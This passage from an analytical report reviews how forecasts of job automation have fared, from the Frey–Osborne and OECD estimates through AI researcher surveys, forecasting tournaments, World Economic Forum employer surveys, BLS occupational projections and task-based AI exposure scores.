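The study's findings are also slightly more favorable to the country copies than those of Arntz and colleagues. Quintini (2019), in a talk also titled *Automation, Skills Use and Training*, reported that differences in risk between Canada and other countries were due roughly equally to the mix of occupations and to what people do within the same occupation. The copies captured only the mix of occupations.

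### Frey and Osborne's reply

Osborne and Frey answered both groups of critics in April 2018. They accepted that their scores ignored differences between workers in the same occupation, but thought these differences were small. They argued that cashiers and taxi drivers do essentially the same job everywhere, and found it hard to believe that variation among truck drivers could explain a gap between 47 and 14 percent. They asked the OECD to publish how risk was distributed within each occupation. Frey repeated this complaint to the New Statesman (2020), saying that the OECD paper had not shown "a single plot or figure" on its central argument.

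This request was reasonable, because showing that bookkeepers' work varies, as Arntz and colleagues had done, does not establish how much of the fall from the 47 percent estimate comes from that variation.

Osborne and Frey also objected that the 2016 equation used workers' sex, age, education and income to predict automation. Under that approach, a raise makes an accountant's job safer, and a taxi driver with a doctorate is less likely to lose work to a self-driving car than one without. The 2016 equation used pay and education as inputs, although their links with automation had been findings of the 2013 study.

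The published coefficients support part of this complaint. Being a woman lowers a score of 0.50 by less than one percentage point, but moving from the lowest of three education levels to the highest lowers it to 0.38. To get the same effect from tasks, a worker would have to spend an extra 11 percent of working time influencing people, and the average respondent spends only 3 percent on that. Education may partly stand in for difficult tasks that the survey missed, but an estimate that depends on it this much is only loosely based on tasks. The objection does not apply to the OECD's 2018 study, which left out demographic variables, as Osborne and Frey acknowledged. That study's US figure was almost as low.

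They also argued that firms reorganize work to suit machines. Farm laborers in 1900 did different tasks depending on soil and weather, yet nearly all farms in rich countries eventually adopted the tractor. This is probably their best argument, because a survey describes jobs as employers organize them now. A bookkeeper may attend meetings only because a person keeps the books. But reorganization can also make a job harder to automate, since an employer who automates the invoices may give the bookkeeper more work with clients.

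Finally, Osborne and Frey proposed to settle the dispute by comparing how accurately each model predicted labels withheld from it, and theirs did better than the OECD's. They considered this the only reasonable test, since the 70 labels were the only data on automatability that either side had. But each label covers a whole occupation, so a model could predict all 70 perfectly and still be wrong about how much one bookkeeper's job differs from another's in automatability. To resolve the dispute, someone would have had to judge a sample of individual jobs, and none of these studies did.

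The US estimates of 47, 9, 38 and 10 percent all go back to the judgments of early 2013. The last three are lower than the first because researchers changed the survey, the equation and the predictors. Axios presented the OECD's figure as part of a trend of economists "scaling back" their forecasts, but no one had revised their view of what machines could do. The calculations also left out the rapid progress of AI in these years. Handel notes that the error rate in a well-known image recognition contest fell from 28 percent in 2010 to 2 percent in 2017, and that AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, beat the world champion in 2016, a decade earlier than expected. If a new group had answered the 2013 question in 2018 and labeled more occupations automatable, all four methods would probably have produced higher figures.

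## 2016 to 2026: AI researchers' dated forecasts

In 2016, 2022 and 2023, Katja Grace, who leads the research project AI Impacts, and several colleagues surveyed researchers who had published at leading AI conferences, using nearly the same questions each time. They asked what machines would be able to do and by when. The respondents knew AI well but had no special training in forecasting. Many of their answers name a specific task and a year, so anyone can check them.

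*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reported the first round. The main question was when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". A smaller group was instead asked when every occupation would be fully automatable, meaning that someone could build machines to do it better and more cheaply than people. Both questions are about technical potential at a future date. Respondents in 2022 and 2023 were told to "think feasibility, not adoption", and to ignore work where being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury.

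### How the dates moved

Each respondent gave three points on a curve, such as the years by which the chance would reach 10, 50 and 90 percent. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve, *F*ᵢ(*t*), to each person's points. It gives the chance, in that person's view, that the event happens within *t* years. They then averaged the curves:

*F*(*t*) = [*F*₁(*t*) + *F*₂(*t*) + … + *F*ₙ(*t*)] / *n*

The published date is the year in which *F*, the average of the respondents' probabilities, reaches 50 percent. It is not the middle respondent's answer, though reviews often call it the median, and firm skeptics can make it considerably later. If 30 percent of respondents thought the event would never happen, the others would have to put its chance at 71 percent, on average, for *F* to reach 50 percent.

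| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 352 | 738 | 2,778 |
| Response rate | 21 percent | 17 percent | 15 percent |
| Every task: 10 percent chance by | 2025 | 2029 | 2027 |
| Every task: 50 percent chance by | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| All occupations: 10 percent chance by | 2036 | 2050 | 2037 |
| All occupations: 50 percent chance by | 2138 | 2164 | 2116 |

The later figures come from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025). The forecast date for AI being able to do every task hardly changed between 2016 and 2022. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022) reported that the expected wait had shortened by about eight years, but the passage of time accounted for six of those years. Over the next 14 months, during which ChatGPT and GPT-4 were launched, the forecast date moved 13 years earlier.

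The 2023 survey covered six publication venues instead of two, but this probably didn't shift the dates by itself, because researchers from the two original conferences gave almost the same date for every task as the others did. The dates for all occupations are less reliable, because only 97 people answered that question in 2016 and 202 in 2022. Some of the change from 2138 to 2164 and then to 2116 may be noise.

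AI Impacts also ran a 2024 survey round with 1,580 researchers. The title of its report, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers: uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought*, indicates that expected dates again moved earlier.

Most of the people invited did not reply. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns that such surveys may attract researchers who are optimistic about their field. For the 2023 round, Grace and colleagues compared samples of respondents and non-respondents, and found that industry researchers were 61 percent as common among respondents as among non-respondents. But few respondents seemed to be enthusiasts for the subject, since only 7.6 percent had thought "a great deal" about when machines would reach this level.

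The forecasts could still depend on who answers the survey. In 2016, respondents who had been undergraduates in Asia expected machines to outperform people at every task within 30 years, while those who had been undergraduates in North America expected it to take 74. That 44-year gap is more than three times the 13-year revision that followed ChatGPT.

### Two questions, 69 years apart

Occupations consist of tasks, so a machine that does every task better than people should also be able to do every occupation. The forecast date for all occupations should therefore be no later than the date for every task. In the 2023 survey it was 69 years later, and the gap was even larger in the two earlier rounds. Different people answered the two questions, so the gap doesn't show that any individual was inconsistent. But respondents were assigned to the questions at random, so the two groups should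 have had similar views.

In their preprint of the 2023 results, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) give several possible reasons why the forecasts for tasks and occupations differed, without choosing among them. Only the question about tasks told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Some people may have thought of physical work when they read "occupations" but not when they read "tasks". Others may have given the date when employers would adopt the machines, although they were told to consider only when automation would be feasible. Respondents also answered the question about all occupations after considering truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and after naming a job they thought would be among the last to be automated.

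The answers about AI researchers suggest that respondents gave later dates when they thought about a particular job. In 2016, North Americans expected machines to do every task within 74 years but gave 124 years for the job of AI researcher. Respondents from Asia gave 30 and 109 years. These answers are hard to reconcile, because AI research is a collection of tasks. The job also involves too little physical work to explain the gap. Respondents could probably think of more obstacles in a job they knew well. In the 2023 survey, when asked to name an occupation likely to be among the last to be automated, respondents most often chose one in computer and mathematical work, the category that includes their own.

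Changing the definition had little effect in another survey of the same community. For *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues asked researchers in 2019 when machines would do more than 90 percent of economically relevant tasks, taken from O*NET, better than the median person paid to do them. This is a much easier standard than doing every task, yet the 50 percent date was 2060, only one year earlier than in the 2016 survey.

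The 2026 review reports the 69-year gap but defines the earlier milestone as the ability to "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human", wording that comes from an older survey by other researchers. This is confusing because a gap between "most professions" and "all occupations" would be reasonable. The actual gap is harder to justify because the two questions were almost the same, and anyone who quotes 2047 without mentioning 2116 is reporting only one of the two answers.

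### Asking for a year or a probability

Grace and colleagues also varied the form of the question. They asked half of the respondents how many years it would take for the chance of the event to reach 10, 50 and 90 percent. They asked the other half for the chance that the event would happen within fixed periods, such as 10, 20 and 50 years. In principle, the two forms should produce consistent answers. Someone who expects a 50 percent chance in 17 years should give a chance above 50 percent for 20 years.

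Researchers asked for a year gave much earlier dates than those asked for a probability. In 2023, the first group gave a 50 percent chance that machines would be able to do every task within 17 years, and the second group gave the same chance within 34 years. The 2016 and 2022 surveys showed the same effect. Grace and colleagues don't know which form of the question is more accurate, so they weighted both equally. Their headline date of 2047 therefore combines estimates of about 2040 and 2057.

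This effect cannot explain the change after 2022, because even the longer answer, 34 years, was shorter than the 37 years the 2022 survey found with both forms combined. The direction of that change is more trustworthy than either date.

### The record on specific tasks

The surveys also covered narrower milestones, with 32 tasks in 2016 and 39 in 2023. A task counts as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could get a machine to do it within a year, even if no laboratory chooses to. A public demonstration therefore shows that a task is feasible, but the task may have become feasible earlier. The table gives the dates by which respondents in 2016 expected a 50 percent chance that each task would be feasible.

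| Task | 50 percent date | When AI met it |
|---|---|---|
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop employee | 2022 | Not by that date |
| Write a simple Python program, such as a sorting routine | 2024 | 2021 |
| Translate about as well as a fluent amateur | 2024 | About 2023, with no single agreed test |
| Write a high-school history essay that earns a high grade | 2026 | 2022 or 2023 |
| Compose a song good enough for the US top 40 | 2027 | Disputed |
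| Drive a truck better and more cheaply than a person | 2027 | Partly, from 2025 |
| Write a New York Times bestseller | 2049 | Disputed |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics contest | 2050 | 2025 |

| Prove new theorems for top journals, routinely and alone | 2059 | Disputed |

The Python milestone can be dated fairly clearly to 2021, when OpenAI published *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*. The paper tested OpenAI's Codex model on 164 short programming problems, many of them harder than writing a sorting routine. Codex solved 29 percent at the first attempt and 70 percent when it had a hundred attempts at each.

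The best evidence on the essay forecast comes from the Advanced Placement exam in US history, which American high-school students take and which includes essays. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) reports that GPT-4 received the highest grade and that the older model behind the first version of ChatGPT received the second-highest. The forecast date was therefore three or four years too late.

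The song forecast is harder to judge because researchers were asked when AI could write a song good enough to chart, and charts also reflect marketing and luck. In November 2025 an AI-generated country song by Breaking Rust topped a Billboard chart of country downloads, but topping that chart takes far fewer sales than reaching the national top 40. The bestseller forecast is hard to judge for the same reason. Driverless trucks began carrying commercial freight on some Texas routes in 2025, but driving those routes is only part of a truck driver's job.

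The largest forecasting error was in mathematics. In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its DeepSeekMath-V2 model had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam contest, where the best human score was 90. The researchers surveyed in 2016 had expected this to happen about 25 years later than it did. The theorem milestone is disputed because it requires a machine to routinely choose and prove its own theorems.

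Even with good forecasts, about half of the events should happen before their 50 percent dates, and the table contains only some of the tasks, so counting early and late cases is not a fair test. But the errors differ by type of work. The forecast dates were about three years too late for the essay and the Python program, and about 25 years too late for the Putnam contest. The clearest case of a date that was too early is laundry, which requires a robot.

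Respondents in 2022 and 2023 gave later dates for the automation of truck drivers, retail salespeople and surgeons than respondents had in 2016, but an earlier date for AI researchers. Grace and colleagues also compared forecasts for 18 tasks with those from the 2016 survey and found that 15 had moved later. Some of that delay may come from the questionnaire, which kept old tasks on the list even if AI could already do them and asked how many years remained. In late 2023, respondents gave the Python routine and the history essay the earliest dates of all 39 tasks, but still placed both in the future.

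### Superforecasters and domain experts

The AI researchers may have made these errors because they were not trained forecasters. A tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit, included both specialists in fields such as AI and "superforecasters", who had been unusually accurate in earlier tournaments. From June to October 2022, its 169 participants made predictions about long-term risks and many short-term questions. By mid-2025, 38 of the short-term questions had an answer, and the institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups had been about equally accurate overall.

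They were less equal on the AI questions. Three of these were about scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems. MATH tests competition mathematics, MMLU tests knowledge of many academic subjects, and QuALITY tests comprehension of long texts. A fourth was about when AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high-school students. Models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025.

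| Actual outcome | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3 percent | 21.4 percent |
| MMLU score | 7.2 percent | 25.0 percent |
| QuALITY score | 20.1 percent | 43.5 percent |
| Olympiad gold by mid-2025 | 2.3 percent | 8.6 percent |
| Average | 9.7 percent | 24.6 percent |

The domain experts gave the actual outcomes about two and a half times the probability that the superforecasters did, but both groups thought each outcome was less likely than not. The experts' median date for the olympiad gold was 2030, five years too late, and the superforecasters' was 2035, ten years too late. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* concludes that respondents underestimated AI progress, "especially superforecasters".

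General forecasting skill therefore did not prevent the miss. Superforecasters often start from how frequently something has happened before, which works badly when progress speeds up. Still, four questions are a small test, and a better language model tends to score higher on all of them, so the misses are more like one large surprise than four separate errors. The tournament also ended a month before ChatGPT appeared.

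### The expert panel since 2025

The institute now runs a regular survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). In August and September 2025, 277 experts (including 63 computer scientists and 60 economists), 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public answered its second wave, according to LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025). One question was how likely AI was to solve or "substantially assist" in solving a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous mathematics problems chosen in 2000, each with a million-dollar prize. By that wording, a proof that a mathematician and a model found together could count.

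The panel also forecasts use at work, which respondents to the conference surveys were told to ignore. Its experts expected generative AI to assist with 4 percent of US work hours in 2025, 8 percent in 2027 and 18 percent in 2030, as quoted on a prediction-market page, *Share of US work hours assisted by AI in 2027?*. The 2025 figure is close to the hour and a half a week that executives reported to Yotzov and colleagues. These forecasts are modest, but the panel's median expert also expected AI to be comparable to a "technology of the century" by 2040. The two views are compatible if adoption starts slowly and continues for a long time.

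The wording of a question also led to a misreported forecast. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy et al., 2025) described scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030, and asked experts what share of the panel would eventually say that each one matched reality best. The average expert's answer for the rapid scenario was 23 percent. The first version of the report presented this as the probability of rapid progress, which the institute later corrected. The two can differ because an expert who is certain that progress will be moderate could still expect 23 percent of colleagues to call it rapid.

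In its eighth wave, in mid-2026, the panel answered a repeated question for the first time, on AI's effect on society by 2040. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* covers these answers and new forecasts of when AI will match people across most kinds of work. Repeating questions to the same panel can show how far individuals revise their forecasts, which the older conference surveys could not. Each round of those surveys drew a new sample, so the 13-year shift after 2022 shows only that the field's average opinion changed.

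## 2016 to 2026: employers' forecasts and official job projections

Researchers can show that a machine is able to do a job, but employers decide whether to buy it, so they might be better at predicting adoption. The best-known series of employer forecasts comes from the World Economic Forum, the Swiss foundation that hosts the annual Davos meeting. It published *Future of Jobs* reports in 2016, 2018, 2020, 2023 and 2025, each based on a new survey of large companies. *The Future of Jobs Report 2023* covered 803 companies with 11.3 million workers, and *The Future of Jobs Report 2025* covered more than 1,000 companies with over 14 million. The average company in both had about 14,000 workers, so the answers describe big businesses better than ordinary workplaces.

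### Machines' share of the work

Since 2018 the Forum has asked companies how they divide work between people and machines, and how they expect to divide it a few years later.

| Edition | Machines' share at the time | Forecast | What later editions found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 29 percent | 42 percent by 2022 | 33 percent in 2020, 34 percent in 2023 |
| 2020 | 33 percent | 47 percent by 2025 | 34 percent in 2023, then the question changed |
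| 2023 | 34 percent | 42 percent by 2027 | The question changed |
| 2025 | 22 percent mainly technology, 30 percent people and technology together | 34 percent mainly technology, 33 percent together, by 2030 | Not yet due |

Employers in 2018 expected machines' share of work to rise by 13 percentage points in four years, but it rose by about five. Employers in 2020 expected a rise of 14 points in five years, but about halfway through that period the share had risen by one point. Employers surveyed in 2023 lowered the forecast to 42 percent by 2027 (release on eTrade for all's *Future of Jobs Report 2023* page). Employers in 2018 had expected that share by 2022, so in effect the date had slipped by five years.

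The respondents to the 2023 survey also expected less automation of physical work than before, and more of reasoning, communicating and coordinating. They forecast that the automated share of tasks in 2027 would range from 35 percent for reasoning and decision-making to 65 percent for information and data processing. Later that year, AI researchers moved their own forecast dates 13 years earlier, but they were forecasting when automation would become feasible, not when it would be adopted.

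The employers' figures are rough, though. Each edition surveyed a different set of companies, so a one-point change means little. The World Economic Forum's 2023 question was also confusing, because it asked what proportion of the time spent on a task "cannot be automated" and is "thus spent by your human workforce". If a company's clerks still type in invoices that software could read, that time can be automated but people spend it, so the question has no correct answer. Some respondents probably reported how much of the time could be automated, and others how much already was.

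In 2025 the Forum added a third category, for work that people and technology do together. According to the summary *WEF Future of Jobs Report 2025 Highlights*, employers said that people mainly did 47 percent of tasks, technology mainly did 22 percent, and the two together did 30 percent. In 2020, employers had forecast that machines would do 47 percent of tasks in 2025. Machines' actual share was 22 percent if none of the shared work counts as theirs and 52 percent if all of it does. The forecast lies inside that range, so we can't tell from these figures whether it was right.

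### Jobs lost and created

The Forum's job forecasts attract more attention than its task shares, and they have been much less stable.

| Edition | Period | Jobs lost | Jobs created | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2015 to 2020 | 7.1 million | 2.0 million | −5.1 million |
| 2018 | 2018 to 2022 | 75 million | 133 million | +58 million |
| 2020 | 2020 to 2025 | 85 million | 97 million | +12 million |
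| 2023 | 2023 to 2027 | 83 million | 69 million | −14 million |
| 2025 | 2025 to 2030 | 92 million | 170 million | +78 million |

The forecast net change in jobs has switched between gain and loss three times in five editions, partly because the editions included different countries and scaled up employers' answers in different ways. The 2023 edition's forecast loss of 14 million jobs was 2 percent of the 673 million jobs in its data.

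The totals also include jobs gained and lost for many reasons other than automation. Employers in 2023 expected investment in the green transition to create the most jobs and slow economic growth to destroy the most. The 2025 edition projects that wider digital access will add a net 9.9 million jobs and AI will add 1.8 million, while robots will remove 4.8 million. Combining so many causes makes these forecasts very hard to check, even after their dates have passed.

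### What representative surveys find

Nearly 75 percent of the companies in the 2023 survey expected to adopt AI by 2027. Germany has good data for comparison because its Institute for Employment Research (IAB) surveys about 15,000 workplaces of all sizes every year. Friedrich and Kagerl (2026), in *Jeder vierte Betrieb nutzt mittlerweile generative KI*, report that 24 percent of German workplaces used generative AI in the second half of 2025 and another 9 percent planned to. Only 5 percent had used it in 2023, though that figure relies on managers' memories of when their workplaces started using it.

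Workplace size explains much of the gap between the two surveys. Among German workplaces with at least 200 employees, 48 percent used generative AI and another 19 percent planned to. The total of 67 percent is not far from the Forum's 75 percent. Among workplaces with fewer than ten employees, 21 percent used it. Industry matters at least as much. In information and communication, 59 percent of workplaces used generative AI, compared with only 13 to 15 percent in construction, health care, hospitality and transport.

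Much of this use is light. Nine in ten workplaces with generative AI relied on generally available tools, and only 45 percent had spent any money on it in the previous financial year. But managers don't always know whether their staff use AI. Friedrich and Kagerl cite a separate survey in which 31 percent of German workers said they used AI for work in 2025, and they regard their own figure as a lower bound.

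Of the two thirds of workplaces that did not use AI, 88 percent saw no suitable use for it, according to IAB's *Fast 90 Prozent der Betriebe ohne KI-Nutzung sehen keine Anwendungsmöglichkeiten*. Most were therefore not waiting for a lower price or clearer rules. Some of their managers may be wrong about AI's usefulness, but their view still slows adoption.

### How the Bureau of Labor Statistics projects jobs

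The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) publishes ten-year projections for about 800 occupations, which students, career counselors and state governments use. Its economists first project the labor force, mainly from population trends, and then the size of the economy and of each industry. Finally, they estimate what share of each industry's jobs an occupation will hold. The projected number of jobs in an occupation is

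*L* = *s*₁*N*₁ + *s*₂*N*₂ + … + *s*ₙ*N*ₙ

where *N* is employment in an industry and *s* is the occupation's share of it. Technology can affect either number. Suppose that an industry with a million jobs grows by 5 percent, while clerks' share of its jobs falls from 10 to 9 percent. The number of clerks then falls from 100,000 to 94,500, or by 5.5 percent, although the industry is growing.

BLS assumes that the economy will be at full employment in the final year of its projections, so its job totals cannot show mass unemployment caused by machines. If AI raised productivity equally in every industry, BLS would project more output but the same number of jobs.

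The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) also assumes that technology will advance at its historical pace. It argues that technology usually takes longer to displace workers than technologists expect, and cites its own study of occupations said to be at risk of automation. But BLS acknowledges in *Employment Projections* (2026) that if progress became much faster, its methods would be "unlikely to yield reasonable results". Because BLS assumes that rapid automation will not happen, its projections are not evidence against it.

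### The accuracy record

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Projections Evaluation* for 2014 to 2024 found that the bureau had correctly projected growth or decline for 86 percent of occupational groups, up from 77 percent in the evaluation for 2012 to 2022. The 86 percent is only slightly better than the 82 percent the bureau would have scored by projecting growth for every group, since just four of the 22 major groups shrank between 2014 and 2024.

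BLS also tests its projections against a harder benchmark, a "naïve model" that assumes every occupation will keep its present share of total employment. It measures the error of each by adding up the gaps between projected and actual shares across all occupations. For 2014 to 2024, the total was 19.6 percentage points for the BLS projections and 21.1 for the naïve model. For 2012 to 2022, it was 17.1 for BLS and 17.8 for the naïve model. The BLS projections were more accurate in both periods, but their error was only 4 to 7 percent smaller.

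The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) also underestimated growth. Occupations grew by 12.9 percent on average between 2014 and 2024, about twice the 6.5 percent it had projected. BLS attributes the gap mostly to the recoveries after the 2008 recession and the pandemic, which it does not try to predict. One very large miss was in transportation and warehousing, where BLS expected 4.8 million jobs in 2024 and there were 6.7 million, according to its *Industry Projections Evaluation*. Frey and Osborne had put most workers in transportation and logistics at high risk of automation.

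The projections have long been too cautious about changes in particular occupations. Veneri (1997) reviewed the projections for 1984 to 1995 and found, as earlier reviews had, that some of the worst errors came from conservative growth rates. The biggest source of error was the projected change in how industries use each occupation, which is where most effects of technology enter the projections. *How unpredictable is technology's impact on the job market* (Heppner, 2025) finds that BLS usually gets the direction right but has understated the total change in the job mix by a factor of two to three. For example, BLS projected that the number of data scientists would grow by 23 percent, but it grew by 553 percent.

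### Allowing for AI

When historical data do not yet reflect a new technology, the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) adjusts its projections only if it finds clear evidence of an effect. Its *Incorporating AI impacts in BLS employment projections* (2025) gives two precedents. In the 2010s, BLS made no adjustment for self-driving trucks, and the number of truck drivers kept growing. In the early 2000s, it did adjust for digital cameras, and projected that jobs in photo processing would fall by 23.6 percent between 2004 and 2014.

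BLS presents the second case as a success, and it did predict the decline before the data showed one. But employment fell by 67 percent, from 86,300 to 28,800, which was nearly three times the projected rate. BLS greatly underestimated the decline even though a replacement technology was already on sale and had obvious advantages.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics took a similar approach to generative AI in its projections for 2023 to 2033, using information available in June 2024. Its economists used published exposure scores to find the occupations most likely to be affected, according to Bureau slides posted by the National Academies. They then considered whether demand would make up for the time AI saved. They projected a 4.4 percent fall in the number of insurance claims adjusters because software can estimate damage from drone photographs. Automated services also compete with personal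 financial advisors, but older clients rarely use them and the population is aging, so the economists projected 17.1 percent growth for advisors.

### How the projections changed

The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) issues new ten-year projections every year, each starting one year later than the last. Because the periods differ, the projections can't be compared exactly, but large revisions should still be visible. The next set, for 2024 to 2034, appears in the BLS's *Industry and occupational employment projections overview and highlights, 2024–34* (2026) and, for some occupations, in its *Artificial intelligence, information technology, and employment, 2024–34* (2026).

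| Occupation | 2023 to 2033 | 2024 to 2034 | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| All occupations | +4.0 percent | +3.1 percent | −0.9 |
| Software developers | +17.9 percent | +15.8 percent | −2.1 |
| Paralegals and legal assistants | +1.2 percent | +0.2 percent | −1.0 |
| Claims adjusters | −4.4 percent | −5.1 percent | −0.7 |
| Medical transcriptionists | −4.7 percent | −4.9 percent | −0.2 |
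| Customer service representatives | −5.0 percent | −5.5 percent | −0.5 |

BLS lowered its outlook for all five exposed occupations, but also for the economy as a whole. Only the outlook for software developers fell clearly more than the average. For the other four occupations, there is little sign that a year of progress in AI changed BLS's view.

The projections for 2025 to 2035, published in August 2026, contain a larger revision. BLS now projects growth of 7.3 percent for computer and mathematical occupations, down from the 10.1 percent reported in Particle.news' *BLS Projects 5.2 Million New Jobs by 2034*, but it raised its projection for all occupations from 3.1 to 3.5 percent. The outlook for data scientists improved slightly, so the cut must fall on other computing jobs, probably including software developers, who are by far the most numerous.

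AI may partly explain the cut. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Artificial Intelligence (AI) impacts on employment projections* lists computing among the fields where the agency concentrated its AI-related changes, along with the arts, law and business administration. It doesn't state how much of the cut came from those changes. Customer service representative jobs are still projected to fall by about 5 percent in a decade.

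### The 18 flagged occupations

In November 2024, BLS named 18 occupations, with a total of about 10 million jobs, that it reasonably expected AI to affect. Employment in this group fell by 0.2 percent between May 2024 and May 2025, while total US employment rose by 0.8 percent, according to a Bloomberg story in the Daily Herald, *US is starting to see heavy job losses*. Excluding medical secretaries and assistants, the group's employment fell by 1.6 percent, the second annual decline in a row.

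The 0.2 percent figure, which includes medical secretaries, is the fairer test of the list. BLS flagged medical secretaries because AI can help with billing and claims, but their numbers grew anyway because health care is booming. Leaving out the fastest-growing occupation after seeing the results would make almost any group look worse. The 1.6 percent figure better describes what happened in occupations where no such boom offset the losses.

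Some of the 18 have shrunk much faster than BLS projected.

| Occupation | BLS projection, 2024 to 2034 | Recent change |
|---|---|---|
| Customer service representatives | −5.5 percent | −4.8 percent, May 2024 to May 2025 |
| Credit authorizers, checkers and clerks | −6.2 percent | −26.2 percent, May 2022 to May 2025 |
| Broadcast announcers and radio disc jockeys | −5.5 percent | −20.8 percent, May 2022 to May 2025 |
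| Sales engineers | +5.5 percent | −13.2 percent, May 2022 to May 2025 |

Customer service lost 130,180 jobs in one year, a percentage decline nearly as large as the one BLS projects over ten years. The other three occupations are not typical, since they had the steepest declines of the 18. Most of their losses also came before the projection period began. Still, BLS knew about much of this decline when it projected that the number of sales engineers would grow.

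None of this proves that AI was the cause. Companies also move call centers abroad, and credit clerks have less to do when high interest rates discourage borrowing. Payroll studies can better separate these causes because they can compare workers of different ages within the same firm.

### The exposure categories of 2026

With its August 2026 projections, BLS began rating occupations' exposure to AI as low, moderate, high or very high. The ratings combine five existing measures. Three estimate what AI could do, and two use records of what people do with Anthropic's Claude and Microsoft's Copilot, according to TechInformed. BLS rated the exposure of 206 occupations, about a quarter of the total, as very high. These include both customer service representatives, whose numbers BLS expects to fall by 5 percent by 2035, and web developers, whose numbers it expects to grow by nearly 4 percent.

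The categories rank occupations against each other, so they cannot show whether exposure is rising across the economy. They are also out of date. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) acknowledges in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories* (2026) that the three theoretical measures assume AI capabilities from mid-2023 at the latest, three years before publication. Most of the five measures also leave out image and video generation, although BLS expects AI to limit demand for animators and graphic designers.

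Usage records have a different weakness, because chatbot users are not a representative sample of workers. Yin and Ogut (2026) report in *Who Uses AI* that computer and mathematical occupations account for 32 percent of consumer conversations with Claude but only 3.4 percent of US employment. This affects a finding in Anthropic's March 2026 study that BLS projects slower growth for occupations with higher observed exposure. In the original data, a one-standard-deviation increase in exposure was associated with 0.70 percentage points less projected growth. When Yin and Ogut reweighted the data to match the workforce, the difference shrank to 0.38 points.

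Even the smaller figure is weak support for either the scores or the projections, because the two were likely to agree somewhat even if both were wrong about the future. BLS had used exposure scores to decide which occupations to examine for AI effects, and one of its sources was the same set of task ratings that Anthropic used to build its measure.

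## 2018 to 2026: exposure scores and the shift to office work

The exposure ratings that BLS published in 2026 draw on research that began in 2018. In 2013 Frey and Osborne had judged whether machines could do an entire occupation. Later researchers scored smaller pieces of work, usually single tasks, and averaged the scores for each occupation. Frey and Osborne had found the highest risk in poorly paid jobs, whereas most of the newer scores are highest for well-paid office work.

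### Three scores from before ChatGPT

In 2018 Erik Brynjolfsson, Tom Mitchell and Daniel Rock published a score called suitability for machine learning. They had a crowd of people use fixed criteria to rate how far machine learning could do individual tasks, then averaged the ratings for each occupation using O*NET's importance weights. In *AI and jobs* (2025), a review of exposure research, del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues point out that these raters knew the jobs but were not experts on machine learning. The average score was about the same in every major occupational group, from management to construction. Brynjolfsson and colleagues expected AI to assist people in occupations that mix high-scoring and low-scoring tasks.

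Edward Felten, Manav Raj and Robert Seamans scored abilities instead of tasks. They took ten applications of AI, such as image recognition and language modeling, and had online workers rate how closely each was related to each human ability in O*NET, such as oral comprehension or arm-hand steadiness. The exposure of an ability is a weighted sum:

*A* = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*₁₀*x*₁₀

Here *x* is how closely an application is related to the ability, and *w* is the application's weight. An occupation's score is the average *A* of its abilities, weighted by their importance in the job. The 2021 version gave all ten applications the same weight. In *How will Language Modelers like ChatGPT Affect Occupations and Industries?* (2023), Felten and colleagues set the weight of language modeling to 1 and the other nine to 0, which turned a general AI score into one for language models. Relatedness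 is a loose standard, because language modeling may be closely related to inductive reasoning without being able to do the reasoning a particular job needs.

Michael Webb based his 2020 score on AI patents, which he found by searching for terms such as "neural network". He extracted verb-noun pairs from their titles, such as "diagnose" and "disease". An O*NET task scores highly if its description contains many of the same pairs. This method avoids expert opinion and covers inventions that already exist, but it can miss a patent that describes the same activity in other words.

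Webb's score and the 2021 score by Felten and colleagues, which both appeared before ChatGPT, tended to rise with pay. Forecasters in 2021 therefore had two published reasons to doubt that low-paid workers were the most exposed. But the two rankings differed in most details. Webb's top group included physicists and water treatment plant operators, while genetic counselors and financial examiners led the Felten ranking.

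### Halving the time a task takes

The most widely used score comes from *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023). Three of the paper's four authors worked at OpenAI, and the fourth was Rock. In the title, "GPTs" refers to both OpenAI's language models and "general-purpose technologies", economists' term for inventions such as the steam engine.

Raters had to imagine a worker of average skill with access to OpenAI's best language model. A task counted as exposed if the model could cut the time it takes by at least half at equal quality, meaning that whoever received the work would not notice or care that a model had helped. The imagined model could handle about 2,000 words of text and knew nothing about the past year unless the user supplied it. Each task received one of three labels:

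- E0, no exposure: the model would not halve the time, or quality would suffer.
- E1, direct exposure: the model could halve the time on its own, through a service like ChatGPT.
- E2, exposure through software: the model could not do so alone, but someone could build software on top of it that would. This includes systems that read or create images.

Repairing faulty equipment is E0 because it has to be done by hand, and translating a text is E1. The rubric's examples of E2 include negotiating a contract, even though many people would have to agree to use the tool. They also include prescribing allergy medication, even though a doctor would still have to make the final decision. Raters therefore judged technical potential and ignored most social and legal obstacles.

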